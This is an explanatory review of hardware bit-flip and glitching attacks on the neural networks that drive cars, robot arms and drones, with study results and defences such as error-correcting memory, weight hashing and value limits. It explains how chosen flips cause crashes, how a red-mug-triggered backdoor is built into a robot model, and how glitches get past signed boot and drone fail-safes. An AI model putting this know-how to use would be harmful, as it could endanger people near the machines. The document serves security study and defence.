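Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of bits mattered much more than the choice of moment, although they conclude that both are needed to expose the system's weaknesses. With chosen bits and random moments, 80.5% of drives ended in a collision. Choosing the moment as well raised this to 85.5%, a difference of 20 drives out of 400. If the drives were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Choosing the moment also made collisions happen sooner, after 5.1 seconds on average instead of 6.9.

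The random moments, though, all came from a 20-second period in which the car was moving fast and the gap had already narrowed. A flip on an empty road might have done less harm at first, but a weight stays wrong until something reloads it, so the flip can still cause a crash when traffic appears later. Timing therefore matters less for an attack on weights than it did for DriveFI's single-frame faults.

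The comparison between sets of bits is also uneven, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random and top-weight tests, while their search could also choose exponent bits, which can change a weight far more. In their tests with random pairs from the 50 most important weights, hazards were about as rare as without a fault. Schmedding and colleagues flipped other kinds of bits as well and found hazards in 22.7% of drives with a fault in a top-50 weight. The two experiments differ in other ways, but testing only sign bits probably makes random and top-weight choices look less dangerous than they are.

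The paper's headline claim is that STAFI found 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative. That figure comes from adding the rates of two kinds of hazard, 42.25% and 76%, which can count the same drive twice, and dividing the sum by the 4% total for the best sign-bit test.

Even so, random testing could easily miss the harmful pairs. The version of Supercombo that Schmedding and colleagues examined has about 5.8 million 32-bit weights. Each weight contains 496 possible pairs of bits, for a total of 2.9 billion pairs. Schmedding and colleagues list twice that number because they count each pair in both orders. Zhao and colleagues cite the same paper for a figure of over 53 billion, which doesn't match either count.

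### Why the studies disagree

The results of DriveFI and STAFI seem to contradict each other because the two studies tested different faults. In DriveFI, Jha and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory and caches, so they left the stored weights intact and disturbed calculations and module outputs, usually for a single frame. In STAFI, Zhao and colleagues assumed that this protection had failed, and left two weights, or two bits of one weight, wrong for the rest of the drive.

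The results from the later studies line up roughly with how long a fault lasts and how carefully someone chose it.

| Fault | Duration | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One random instruction on the graphics processor | An instant | 0.1% |
| Every use of one type of instruction | Whole drive | 1.1% |
| Two random bits in openpilot's weights | Whole or rest of drive | 0% to 0.1% |
| Two random bits in one weight of Learning by Cheating | Whole drive | 5.9% |
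| Two bits in one of its 50 most important weights | Whole drive | 14% |
| Two bits chosen for their effect on openpilot's path | Rest of drive | 80.5% to 85.5% |

The systems also differ in redundancy. The Nvidia and Baidu systems used a laser scanner as well as cameras, and Nvidia's had a separate network that detected free space on the road. If one network missed an obstacle, another part of the system could still detect it. openpilot depends much more heavily on a single network.

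### Would error-correcting memory stop these flips?

Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory doesn't correct them. That is true only if both wrong bits are in the same block of 64 data bits. If they are in different blocks, the memory corrects both before the network uses the values.

A 64-bit block holds two 32-bit weights. The STAFI search can take its two bits from any of the top 100 weights, which are spread over a network of millions of weights, and it doesn't require the bits to share a block. Standard error correction would undo the attack unless both flips happened to fall in the same block.

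Schmedding and colleagues put both flips in one weight, so the memory could not correct them but would still detect them. The car's software could then reload the model or hand over to the driver. On the graphics card in the GPUThor attack, programs kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after such a detection, less than the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames a second. The likely result is at most a frame or so of wrong steering, followed by an interruption in driving, which has its own dangers.

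The collision rates in both studies therefore apply mainly to computers that lack error correction or have it switched off. On a computer with error correction running, an attacker would need to flip three or more bits in one block in a pattern that happens to look like a correctable error, and the resulting weight would also have to be harmful.

### Would the driver or the emergency brake prevent the crash?

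openpilot requires an attentive driver, and many cars also have automatic emergency braking. Zhao and colleagues don't describe a simulated driver or an emergency brake in their tests, so their 85.5% is best read as the collision rate when nobody intervenes. An earlier openpilot study, *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), did include a driver, who noticed alarms or unusual behaviour and acted 2.5 seconds later.

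That reaction time might be enough to handle a sudden acceleration. Suppose the car is 39 metres behind one doing 20 mph and starts to accelerate from 35 mph at 2 metres per second squared. It would hit the other car after about 3.7 seconds. A driver who braked after 2.5 seconds would have 16 metres left and could avoid the collision by braking firmly. When the flips steered the car to one side, collisions came after 2.9 seconds on average, which would leave the same driver 0.4 seconds to act.

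Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a driver and an emergency brake. They changed the outputs of openpilot's network, not its weights. Without intervention, every drive ended in an accident. A driver with a 2.5-second reaction time prevented 40% of the accidents caused by a wrong distance to the car ahead and 48% of those caused by a wrong road curvature.

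An emergency brake with its own sensor prevented all of the accidents caused by a wrong distance, but only 41% of those caused by a wrong curvature. When the brake relied on the corrupted distance, it prevented just 19% of the accidents caused by a wrong distance. Some cars switch off their own emergency braking while openpilot is driving.

These percentages can't be applied directly to Zhao and colleagues' collisions, because a corrupted weight may disturb several outputs at once. But they suggest that an independent emergency brake would make forward collisions much rarer, and that steering errors would remain a problem.

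The simulator also lacks the panda, a small interface device that, in a real car, blocks openpilot commands outside fixed limits. Chen and colleagues had to write their own version of this check, which limited acceleration to 2 metres per second squared and braking to 3.5. A corrupted network can still cause a crash within such limits, but it would take longer.

### Old software and simulated roads

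Zhao and colleagues ran their main tests on openpilot 0.8.9, a version from 2021, and a smaller test on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network with 16-bit weights. In the smaller test, bit flips chosen for acceleration caused a forward collision in 27.5% of 40 drives. The newer version is therefore vulnerable too, although this test covered only two of the four driving situations.

The newer version had no side collisions, but this is weak evidence about its steering, because the researchers had searched only for flips that cause acceleration, and such flips caused no side collisions in the old version either. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.10.3*, the company trains the model in a simulator with added physical disturbances so that it learns to cope with them. This might help a car recover from a small steering error, but it doesn't train the model to handle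 corrupted weights. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the later *openpilot 0.11*, and neither they nor Schmedding and colleagues tested 8-bit weights, in which a single flip can do only limited damage.

The simulator can also cause problems of its own. In Chen and colleagues' tests, openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 drives with no attack, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. In Schmedding and colleagues' tests, it crossed a lane line in 10% of normal drives. A system that already struggles in simulation may tolerate faults less well there than on a real road. In Zhao and colleagues' fault-free drives, the car never collided and left the lane only 1% of the time, so the simulator alone can't explain the collisions in their drives with faults. Zhao and colleagues list tests on real vehicles as future work.

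## What happens to a robot or drone when its model is corrupted?

In the openpilot tests, the planner rejected some corrupted outputs and handed control back to the driver. A robot that runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model has no separate planner to reject corrupted outputs. In simulation, flipping one to five chosen bits made some of these models fail every task, while others needed a hundred or more flips.

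### How a VLA model produces movement

A VLA model takes an instruction such as "put the block in the bowl" and outputs an action. For a typical arm, an action is seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it, and one to open or close the gripper. Many models output several actions at once, for example the next eight. Ordinary software then converts each action into motor commands.

The models differ in how they turn their internal numbers into an action. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared three designs:

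- **Direct regression** (OpenVLA-OFT). The last layer computes each of the seven numbers as a weighted sum, much as openpilot's network computes distances. Any error in the sum goes straight into the movement.
- **Discrete action tokens** (OpenVLA). The range of each number consists of 256 small bins. The model scores every bin and picks the highest, as a language model picks its next word. A small error usually leaves the winner unchanged, but once another bin wins, the movement can jump to anywhere in the range.
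- **Flow matching** (π0 and π0.5). The model starts from random numbers *x* and refines them into an action. In π0 this takes ten steps, and in each step the network computes a correction *v* from the camera images and the current numbers, then replaces *x* with *x* − *v*/10. A wrong weight distorts all ten corrections, but later steps may partly undo an error from an earlier one.

### A few flips for some models, hundreds for others

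Gao and colleagues attacked models with 8-bit weights. Their search used gradients to rank the bits, as earlier attacks on classifiers did, but it scored each flip by how far it pushed the robot's actions in one fixed direction. They tested the corrupted models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Model | Task group | Success before | Chosen flips | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
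| OpenVLA (tokens) | Spatial | 88% | 3 | 0% |
| OpenVLA (tokens) | Object | 80% | 5 | 0% |
| OpenVLA (tokens) | Goal | 83% | 2 | 0% |
| OpenVLA (tokens) | Long | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| π0 (flow matching) | Spatial | 70% | about 100 | 0% |
| π0 (flow matching) | Object | 87% | 100 | 3% |
| π0.5 (flow matching) | Spatial | 93% | 300 | 0% |

Random bit flips had little effect. After 300 of them, OpenVLA still completed 80% to 90% of the Spatial tasks, and π0.5 completed 97%. OpenVLA's 0% success rates come from 30 or 50 attempts each, so the true rates could be as high as 12% or 7%, respectively.

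For the direct-regression model, three chosen flips shifted the action by 0.83 on average, slightly more than the typical size of an action (0.80). With 300 random flips, the shift was about 0.004. Gao and colleagues also report that one chosen flip near the output was enough to make this model fail the simulated tasks.

It isn't clear why flow matching holds up better. There is some evidence that the refinement steps shrink errors. When the researchers changed the random starting numbers, only 4% to 38% of the change remained in the final action. But three chosen bit flips shifted π0's action by 57% of its typical size, compared with 62% for OpenVLA. OpenVLA then failed every Spatial task, while π0 kept about half its successes even with 30 flips. So the size of the error in a single action doesn't predict whether the robot will fail. Errors also build up over the roughly 200 steps of a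 task, and some models may recover from them better than others.

The number of flips needed also depends on how good the search is. When Gao and colleagues searched for flips that made π0's actions larger in any direction, they needed about 1,000, ten times as many as with a fixed direction. A better search might need fewer than 100. OpenVLA failed after two flips even with coarser weights of 4 bits each. In a second simulator with a different robot, the token design's success rate fell to zero after three flips on one task and ten on another.

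### Twenty attempts with a real arm

Gao and colleagues also tested a real six-joint robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It ran a version of π0.5 trained for real robots. A collaborator changed the model's weights in software to match the effect of 100 chosen bit flips, and the arm failed all 20 attempts. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original weights and 16 of 20 with 100 random flips, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

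The trial shows that corrupted weights can stop a real robot from doing its job. It is weaker evidence for the value of a careful search, because the chosen and random flips also differed in bit position and layer. Of the 100 chosen flips, 96 hit the top bit of a weight, and 99 were in the layer that outputs the action. The random flips were spread over the whole model and all eight bit positions, so only about 12 would have hit a top bit. Random top-bit flips in the output layer might also have stopped the arm, but the researchers didn't test that.

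### A backdoor triggered by a red mug

The owner of a robot that fails every task will soon switch it off, but a backdoor is harder to notice. Gao and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a checkerboard pattern, but the bit flips also ruined the model's behaviour when the pattern was absent.

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that attacked openpilot, succeeded with 68 bit flips and no retraining. The trigger was an ordinary object, in most tests a red mug, placed in view of the robot's camera.

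The first of the attack's two parts, the selector, uses 60 flips to turn one neuron into a detector for the mug. The network already contains features that respond to colours and shapes, and the flips change how the neuron combines them. The neuron's sum becomes strongly positive for parts of the image that show the mug and negative for everything else. The network then applies a function called GELU to the sum, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces strongly negative ones almost to zero.

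The second part, the amplifier, uses the other eight flips on a single weight that passes the neuron's output to the next layer. Suppose this weight becomes 100 and the neuron's sum is 5 when the mug is in view and −5 otherwise. GELU turns these sums into about 5 and −0.0000014, so the next layer receives about 500 when the mug is in view and −0.00014 when it isn't.

The attack requires both the selector flips and the amplifier flips. With the mug in view, a robot running one model, GR00T N1.7, completed 95% of tasks with only the selector flips, nearly as many with only the amplifier flips, and 7.5% with both.

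OneFlip, a backdoor attack that flips one bit in an image classifier, needed far fewer flips because the attacker designed an image pattern to activate an existing neuron. An attacker who uses an everyday object as the trigger has to build a detector for it into the network.

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, which uses flow matching, on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. They built a separate set of flips for each combination of model and group. The attack success rate was between 90% and 100%. It combines the relative drop in task success when the trigger is present with the share of normal success that remains:

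attack success = (*T*₀ − *T*₁)/*T*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀.

Here *T* is task success with the trigger in view, *C* is task success in clean scenes (with no added objects), and 0 and 1 mean before and after the flips. For OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial tasks, success with the mug in view fell from 97.2% to 9.9%, while success in clean scenes rose from 97.6% to 98.0%, so the formula gives 90.2%. Across all the tests, clean success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

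The detector was fairly specific. A blue mug next to a red box rarely triggered it, but orange mugs triggered it more often. With an orange mug in view, the robot completed between 65% and 83% of tasks, depending on the mug's angle. An owner might notice this problem without suspecting an attack.

Random flips had a very different effect in Zhao and colleagues' tests than in Gao and colleagues'. Flipping 68 random bits reduced success to zero with or without the mug. The models had 16-bit floating-point weights (BF16), in which one bit in 16 is the top exponent bit, so 68 random flips have about a 99% chance of hitting at least one of these. The 8-bit weights in Gao and colleagues' study have no such bit, so the amplifier might not work as well on them.

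### Could an attacker deliver these flips?

Both teams changed the weights in software and assumed that the attacker knew the weights and could flip any bit in them. This is plausible for a few flips. By the formula that Abumandour and colleagues give for Rowhammer, and with the median memory module they cite, an attacker who had searched one gigabyte would have about an 84% chance of finding suitable cells for three particular bits, but practically no chance for 68 or 100.

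An attacker could improve these odds by searching more memory or accepting substitute bits. GPUThor produced more than 100,000 flips per gigabyte on one graphics card, so the main obstacle is now flipping the right bits without damaging other weights. This matters most for the backdoor, because a stray flip in a floating-point weight could ruin the model and reveal the attack.

### From failed tasks to dangerous movements

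Zhao and colleagues measured how far the robot's actions departed from normal and how often it completed its task, but not whether its movements were dangerous. A run would count as a failure whether the arm stopped short of the bowl or swept everything off the table, so a low success rate does not show that the robot would injure anyone.

Gao and colleagues checked for unsafe commands by feeding recorded scenes to a corrupted OpenVLA model, without a moving robot. Three bit flips reversed the gripper command on 99% of steps and left the arm's motion almost unchanged. A robot with this fault could reach for a cup normally but open its gripper when it should close it. With 30 flips, 60% of commands were outside their normal range and 41% reversed direction.

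Speed and range limits in the robot's ordinary software could block many out-of-range commands. They would not stop a reversed command of normal size, because it looks like a legitimate movement. To detect the error, the software would need information about the robot's intended task or whether a person is in the way.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, caused real hardware faults instead of changing the model in software. They aimed electromagnetic pulses at a small Nvidia Jetson computer while it ran a VLA model that controlled a real arm. The arm lunged abruptly, and the researchers write that it twice "attempted to pinch the paper author". One sequence of video frames, lasting 0.56 seconds, shows it lunging towards an operator's hand.

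Some faults affected only one calculation, while others stayed in memory and kept disturbing the arm. The faults also got past a check for invalid numbers. This is the most direct evidence so far that a hardware fault in a robot's model can endanger a person. However, the attacker needed physical access to the computer, and making an arm lunge is easier than making it perform a chosen movement.

### Drones and other learned navigation

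Most fault studies on drones use random errors, so their results apply more to accidents than to attacks. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), Wan, Anwar and colleagues trained a network to fly a simulated drone indoors using a front camera. They then flipped random bits in different places and measured how far the drone flew before hitting something.

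Flips in the weights shortened flights more than brief flips in the network's intermediate results. Flips in the camera image mattered least, because they affected only one frame and the rest of the image still showed the obstacles. The last layer, which chooses the drone's next movement, was the most fragile. In a simpler test, where a network had to cross a grid, a fault that lasted one step had a negligible effect, while one that stayed in memory was much more harmful. Lasting faults also caused more accidents in the driving experiments.

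In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) tested a drone that navigated with conventional software instead of a learned model. They simulated 300 flights in each environment and introduced one single-bit fault per flight.

| Environment | Successful flights without a fault | With one fault | Increase in longest flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 74% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 74% |
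| Few obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 63% |
| Many obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 93% |

The extra flight time matters because a small drone's battery limits how long it can fly. The drop in success is surprisingly large, given that thousands of random faults in the DriveFI tests caused no dangerous situation for a car. The difference is probably because the drone follows a planned path for longer. If a fault moves a waypoint, the drone may keep flying towards it until an obstacle forces it to plan again, whereas the car's software replaced its outputs many times a second.

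Drones also tend to have slower computers. *VAP*, by Wan and colleagues, describes a drone that takes 0.87 seconds to turn sensor data into a flight command. At its average speed of 2.8 metres per second, it flies 2.4 metres in that time, and its cameras detect objects only up to 4.5 metres ahead. With random faults and no protection, 12.2% of its simulated missions failed, counting both crashes and missions in which the drone couldn't find a route before its battery ran out. *VAP* notes that a small change of path is less likely to cause a collision in open air than on a road.

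How long a decision lasts also explains a result in *CREATE*, in which researchers disturbed the calculations of an AI agent playing Minecraft. A language model broke each task into subtasks, and a smaller network chose the individual movements. The agent's success collapsed when about two in 100 million bits in the language model's calculations were wrong, but the smaller network tolerated an error rate about 5,000 times as high. The smaller network makes a new decision at every step, so the next one can correct a mistake, while one bad subtask can send the agent the wrong way for hundreds of steps.

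The smaller network's tolerance for errors also depended on what the agent was doing. Errors did little harm while the agent wandered looking for trees, but they could ruin the attempt once it had to strike a particular tree repeatedly. A household robot would probably also tolerate more errors while crossing an empty kitchen than while pouring hot water.

Bit errors from low chip voltage also reduce the share of successful flights by learned drone controllers, according to *BERRY* (2023).

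### Speed, force and nearby people

The harm a corrupted model can do depends partly on the energy of the machine it controls. The figures below use the kinetic energy formula ½*mv*², or *mgh* for a fall. The masses and speeds are invented but reasonable, except for the drone's flying speed, which comes from *VAP*.

| Machine | Assumed movement | Energy | People usually nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
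| Light arm | 3 kg at 1 m/s | 1.5 joules | An operator within reach |
| Large industrial arm | 100 kg at 2 m/s | 200 joules | Often kept out by a fence |
| Delivery robot | 50 kg at 1.5 m/s | 56 joules | Pedestrians |
| Small drone, flying | 1 kg at 2.8 m/s | 4 joules | Depends on the route |
| Small drone, falling | 1 kg from 50 metres | 490 joules | Anyone below |
| Humanoid, falling over | 60 kg from 1 metre | 590 joules | People working beside it |

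The light arm has the least energy, but it can still injure someone by pinching. The force then comes from the motor rather than the arm's speed, and it lasts as long as the command does. This force equals the motor's torque divided by the distance from the joint. A motor with a torque of 30 newton-metres presses with 60 newtons half a metre from the joint and with 300 newtons at 10 centimetres, about the weight of a 30-kilogram object. But a fixed arm can reach only a limited area, so keeping people out of that area protects them even if the model is completely wrong.

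A corrupted model could steer a mobile robot out of its area, such as off a pavement or towards a staircase, where the traffic or the drop is more dangerous than the robot's own weight and speed. Many robots check for collisions before they move, but a fault can also affect this check. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, studied chips used for this check. These chips, which contain no neural network, store the space a robot will pass through on each possible movement. One flipped bit can change that stored shape, so that a path through an obstacle appears clear.

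Humanoids can reach like a robot arm and move around like a mobile robot, and they can also fall on someone. Nvidia designed the GR00T family of models for humanoids, but Zhao and colleagues tested GR00T only on simulated arm tasks. In many humanoids, a separate controller keeps the robot upright. It might keep the robot balanced despite the odd arm movements of a corrupted VLA model, or a sudden lunge might make the robot fall, but none of these studies tested this.

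Drones often divide the work similarly, with a small flight controller keeping the drone level and a second computer handling navigation. If only the navigation network is corrupted, the drone is more likely to fly into something than to fall. But a drone can fall if its onboard computer crashes and the recovery software is poor, according to *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025).

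The flight controller also runs the fail-safe, which can make the drone hover, return, land or stop its motors when something goes wrong. *Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that voltage glitches could suppress these responses in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. The tests used a simplified version of PX4's software on a development board, not a drone in flight. An attacker who could do the same to a real drone could disable its fail-safe without changing any neural network.

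## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

No single protection covers every place where a fault can occur. After detecting an error, the machine still has to deal with it while moving.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) repairs single flips, but it can miss three or more flips in the same block, as well as any error in a calculation. According to Lin and colleagues, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on the graphics cards in the GPUThor study and reduces their speed by up to 10%. These cards appear to keep one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is half the check data usually kept for main memory. The drawback is that larger blocks are more likely to contain two flips.

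After ECC corrects a single flip, the machine can keep running. A double flip stops every program on one of these cards until it is reset, and the reset also replaces the affected row with a spare. But each bank of memory has only eight spares, and the researchers' hammering used up one bank's spares within 18 hours. Nvidia's server cards from the A100 onwards can stop only the program that hit the error. That helps customers who share a card in a data centre, but in a car the stopped program may be the one that controls the driving.

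A sudden jump in corrected errors can serve as an early warning. GPUThor caused far more single flips than double ones, so a car could pull over after such a jump, before an uncorrectable error occurs. But Lin and colleagues warn that Nvidia's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They also suggest stronger codes such as Chipkill, which withstand more flips per block but need more memory and bandwidth.

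According to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), Nvidia advises monitoring error counts and unexpected resets, and says a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. Nvidia also recommends switching on the IOMMU, which makes it harder to take over the whole computer but doesn't protect weights in the GPU's own memory.

### Refreshing memory before it flips

The simplest defence against Rowhammer is to refresh the memory more often, but this quickly drives up energy use. Refreshing already accounts for about 35% of energy consumption, according to *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network*. Bits flip after fewer row openings in LPDDR4 memory than in DDR3, and making up for the difference would require refreshing about 29 times as often.

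Manufacturers use trackers that refresh only the neighbours of frequently opened rows, but attackers can fool existing trackers with decoy rows. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims describes a newer method called Refresh Management, which gives neighbouring cells more time to recover when a row is opened too often. The DDR5 and GDDR6 standards include it, but Sims cites studies indicating that processors with DDR5 memory controllers don't yet use it. Lin and colleagues also recommend counting how often each row is opened, so that decoys can't push a hammered row out of the tracker.

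Better tracking can use little extra energy. *DAPPER* (2025) proposes a tracker that also withstands attackers who try to slow the memory down by triggering needless refreshes. In memory where bits flip after 500 row openings, the tracker uses 0.1% more energy with ordinary programs and 1.1% more during such an attack. Where bits flip after 125 openings, it uses as much as 7.5% more during an attack.

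Refresh defences prevent bit flips, so the machine doesn't have to respond to them. But they don't protect against glitching or particle strikes, and the owner of an existing car can't add them because they are part of the memory chip or its controller. Software could still keep the weights out of vulnerable memory. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which presents a Rowhammer attack on networks running on a processor's built-in graphics unit, suggests this as one countermeasure.

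### Voltage monitors, signed boot and encrypted weights

A voltage monitor is a small circuit that resets the chip when the supply voltage leaves its permitted range. A clock monitor resets the chip when clock ticks come too early or too late. These monitors stop crude glitches but can miss very short ones, as well as electromagnetic or laser pulses aimed at another part of the chip.

A reset is harmless in a parked car but leaves a moving one without its driving computer. Vehicle power supplies are also noisy, so a very sensitive monitor would cause needless resets. One compromise is to make the monitor more sensitive during start-up, when the known attacks on Tesla's computers took place, and less sensitive on the road.

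With signed boot, the computer checks the manufacturer's signature on each piece of software before running it, and doesn't start if a check fails. If the signature also covers the weights, this protects the weight file on flash storage, but it can't detect a bit that flips in main memory afterwards.

The check is also vulnerable. Kühnapfel and colleagues glitched Tesla's start-up check about once in every 206 attempts. A common countermeasure is to do the comparison twice. If the two glitches were independent and equally difficult, an attacker would need about 206 × 206, or 42,000, attempts. At the researchers' rate of 33 attempts a second, the average time to success would rise from six seconds to 21 minutes. That is still practical on a workbench, so designers often add random delays, which make the glitch harder to time.

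Encryption protects the weights from theft as long as the attacker can't extract the key. It doesn't protect them from bit flips in main memory if the computer decrypts them before storing them there. Some processors encrypt the memory itself, in which case the effect of a flip depends on the encryption method. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips exactly one bit of the decrypted weight, so the attack works as it would without encryption. With methods that scramble whole 16-byte blocks, the same flip turns the entire block into random values.

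For a model with 8-bit weights, that would be like flipping about 64 random bits, which such models usually tolerate. In a 32-bit floating-point model, the block holds four weights, and there is a 94% chance that at least one of them has its top exponent bit set, which usually makes that weight enormous. The attacker could no longer choose how the car misbehaves but could still ruin the model.

### How long can a wrong weight go unnoticed?

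A more direct approach is to check the weights while the machine is running. A hash function such as SHA-256 condenses a file of any size into a short number, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different number. The computer can store the hash of the correct weights in advance, then hash the current weights later and compare the two.

In *BridgeHammer*, hashing the 24.3 MiB of weights in an 8-bit ResNet-50 took 206 milliseconds, and the time grew roughly in proportion to their size. If the hashes differed, the software cancelled the calculation before the graphics unit could use the weights. But the software checked the hashes only once, when it loaded the model, so it would miss any later bit flip.

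Suppose the computer repeats the check every *T* seconds. A flip at a random moment goes undetected for *T*/2 seconds on average and *T* at worst, during which a vehicle at speed *v* travels

average distance = *vT*/2, worst distance = *vT*.

The table gives these distances for a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The last column assumes a network the size of openpilot's Supercombo, with 5.8 million 32-bit weights. At the speed measured in *BridgeHammer*, each check would take about 0.19 seconds.

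| Time between checks | Average distance | Worst distance | Share of time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 3 metres | 6 metres | 94% |
| 1 second | 15 metres | 30 metres | 19% |
| 10 seconds | 150 metres | 300 metres | 2% |
| 1 minute | 900 metres | 1,800 metres | 0.3% |

The time the check takes can add up to 6 metres to the distance. The average distance applies to accidental faults. An attacker who can work out the schedule would flip the bits just after a check, so designers should plan for the worst-case distance.

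In Zhao and colleagues' simulations of openpilot, bit flips chosen to steer the car to one side caused collisions after 2.9 seconds on average. A check every second would leave a little under two seconds to respond, while a check every ten seconds would usually come too late. Hashing a large robot model with seven billion 8-bit weights at the same speed would take nearly a minute, although a faster processor or a simpler checksum would shorten this.

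After an alarm, the computer can reload the model from flash storage, but it needs another way to control the machine in the meantime. It should also put the new copy in a different part of memory, since the same weak cell could flip again.

Checking a hash of the weights can't reveal errors in calculations or changes to the program code, and an attacker with full control of the computer could switch the check off. To make that harder, a manufacturer could have each vehicle prove its condition to a remote server. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) describes a prototype that reports signs of Rowhammer this way, but it guarantees integrity only at the moment of the check.

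### Guarding only the most important weights

Protecting every weight can use a lot of memory. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes would add about 0.9 gigabytes to a robot model with seven billion 8-bit weights. The most damaging bits in such models cluster in a few layers, so the researchers tested whether protecting only those layers would be enough.

They assumed, without building the protection, that nobody could change the protected weights. They then removed these weights from the list of possible targets and searched again for the most damaging bit flips among the rest. The second search was essential because the original one had picked its top flips from one early layer. Protecting that layer and repeating the same flips would have made the defence look perfect, even though an attacker who knew about it would choose other bits.

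The closed-loop test used a simulated robot arm that completed 90% of its tasks without an attack.

| Protected weights | Success after 3 flips | After 10 flips | After 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| One early layer (3.1% of weights) | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| A random selection (3.0%) | 10% | Not tested | Not tested |

The choice of weights matters, because protecting a random selection of almost the same size barely helped. When the early layer was protected, the new search selected flips in later layers, which did less damage. The 60% comes from 30 attempts, so the true rate could be from 41% to 77%.

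Gao and colleagues ran an open-loop test, in which the model's outputs did not move the robot, and counted a model as broken once its actions shifted by more than 0.5 on average. Without protection, the model broke after three bit flips. Protecting only the layer that outputs the action made no difference. Protecting an early layer as well, for a total of 5.3% of the weights, raised the breaking point to 100 flips. Extending protection to the first six layers, about a fifth of the model, brought no further gain.

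With one check byte for every eight bytes of weights, protecting 5.3% of the weights would take about 46 megabytes, instead of the 0.9 gigabytes needed to protect them all. But the method didn't work for π0, which refines its actions in several steps. Protecting 14% of the part that generates its actions didn't stop the attack, because the new search found enough damaging bits elsewhere. Even without protection, it takes about 100 chosen flips to make π0 fail, so it needs the defence less.

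### Hiding the check bits inside the weights

In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) protected selected layers without using extra memory. They measured which layers random bit flips harm most, then calculated check bits for the most significant bits of those layers' weights. The check bits replace the least significant bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where such a small change hardly affects accuracy.

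An error-correcting code fails if an attacker puts too many errors into one group of weights. In one test, the code could correct four errors in each group of 24 weights. An attack with 500 chosen flips exceeded that limit in 22 groups and cut an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%. The researchers then used a secret key to spread neighbouring weights over different groups. With the same 500 flips, no group had more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

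In tests on a small language model with the defence but not its secret grouping, an attacker who understood the code needed about 600 bit flips to do the damage that 26 did to the unprotected model. With the secret grouping, even 1,300 flips did no lasting damage unless the attacker had the key.

The defence failed on a classifier with 1,000 categories. It repaired every protected weight, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also corrupted weights in the unprotected 90% of the model. The tests generally assumed that the weights carrying the check bits stayed intact, but an attacker who knew about the scheme might target them.

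In a related hardware design, a circuit checks the weights as they travel from memory to the processor, so *T* is at most the time between two uses of a weight, usually one frame. The circuit added 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its power use, and caused no delay. When it finds an error, it raises a flag, and software has to repair the weights. These figures come from a design for a very small accelerator, with an 8 × 8 grid of arithmetic units, so they could be different in a car's chip.

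### Limits on the network's internal values

Another approach leaves wrong weights in place and limits their effect. The designer runs the intact network on many ordinary images and records the largest value each layer produces. If a layer later produces a value above its recorded maximum, the software lowers it.

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested this on networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. They flipped ten random sign or exponent bits and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong.

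| Network | No protection | Large values cut to the limit | Large values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet | 62.4% | 54.9% | 1.2% |

Setting out-of-range values to zero worked much better than cutting them to the limit, probably because a value cut to the limit is still as large as any the layer normally produces. In a separate test with single bit flips in the weights, checking for values outside the limits caught about 99% or more of the errors that changed an answer. Nearly all of these errors came from flips in the top exponent bit.

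This also explains the method's main weakness. Flips in 8-bit weights cause much smaller changes, so the results may stay within the normal range. Geissler and colleagues didn't test 8-bit models. Attackers can also choose flips that keep values in range, as *SBFA* and *TFL* did with the weights of language models.

Schmedding and colleagues added such limits to Learning by Cheating, the research network that drives without human supervision. Of the four corrupted versions they report in detail, two had a fault in layer 10 or 30, and there the limits cut the accident rate from 100% to zero. The other two had a fault in one of the last two layers. The limits barely helped them, and accident rates stayed at 100% and 78%. An error that late reaches the steering almost directly, and a value cut to the limit can still be far from the correct one.

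The extra computing is small, and the car can usually keep driving after a correction. If the fault produces an infinite or undefined number, the software has to repeat the calculation or switch to a backup.

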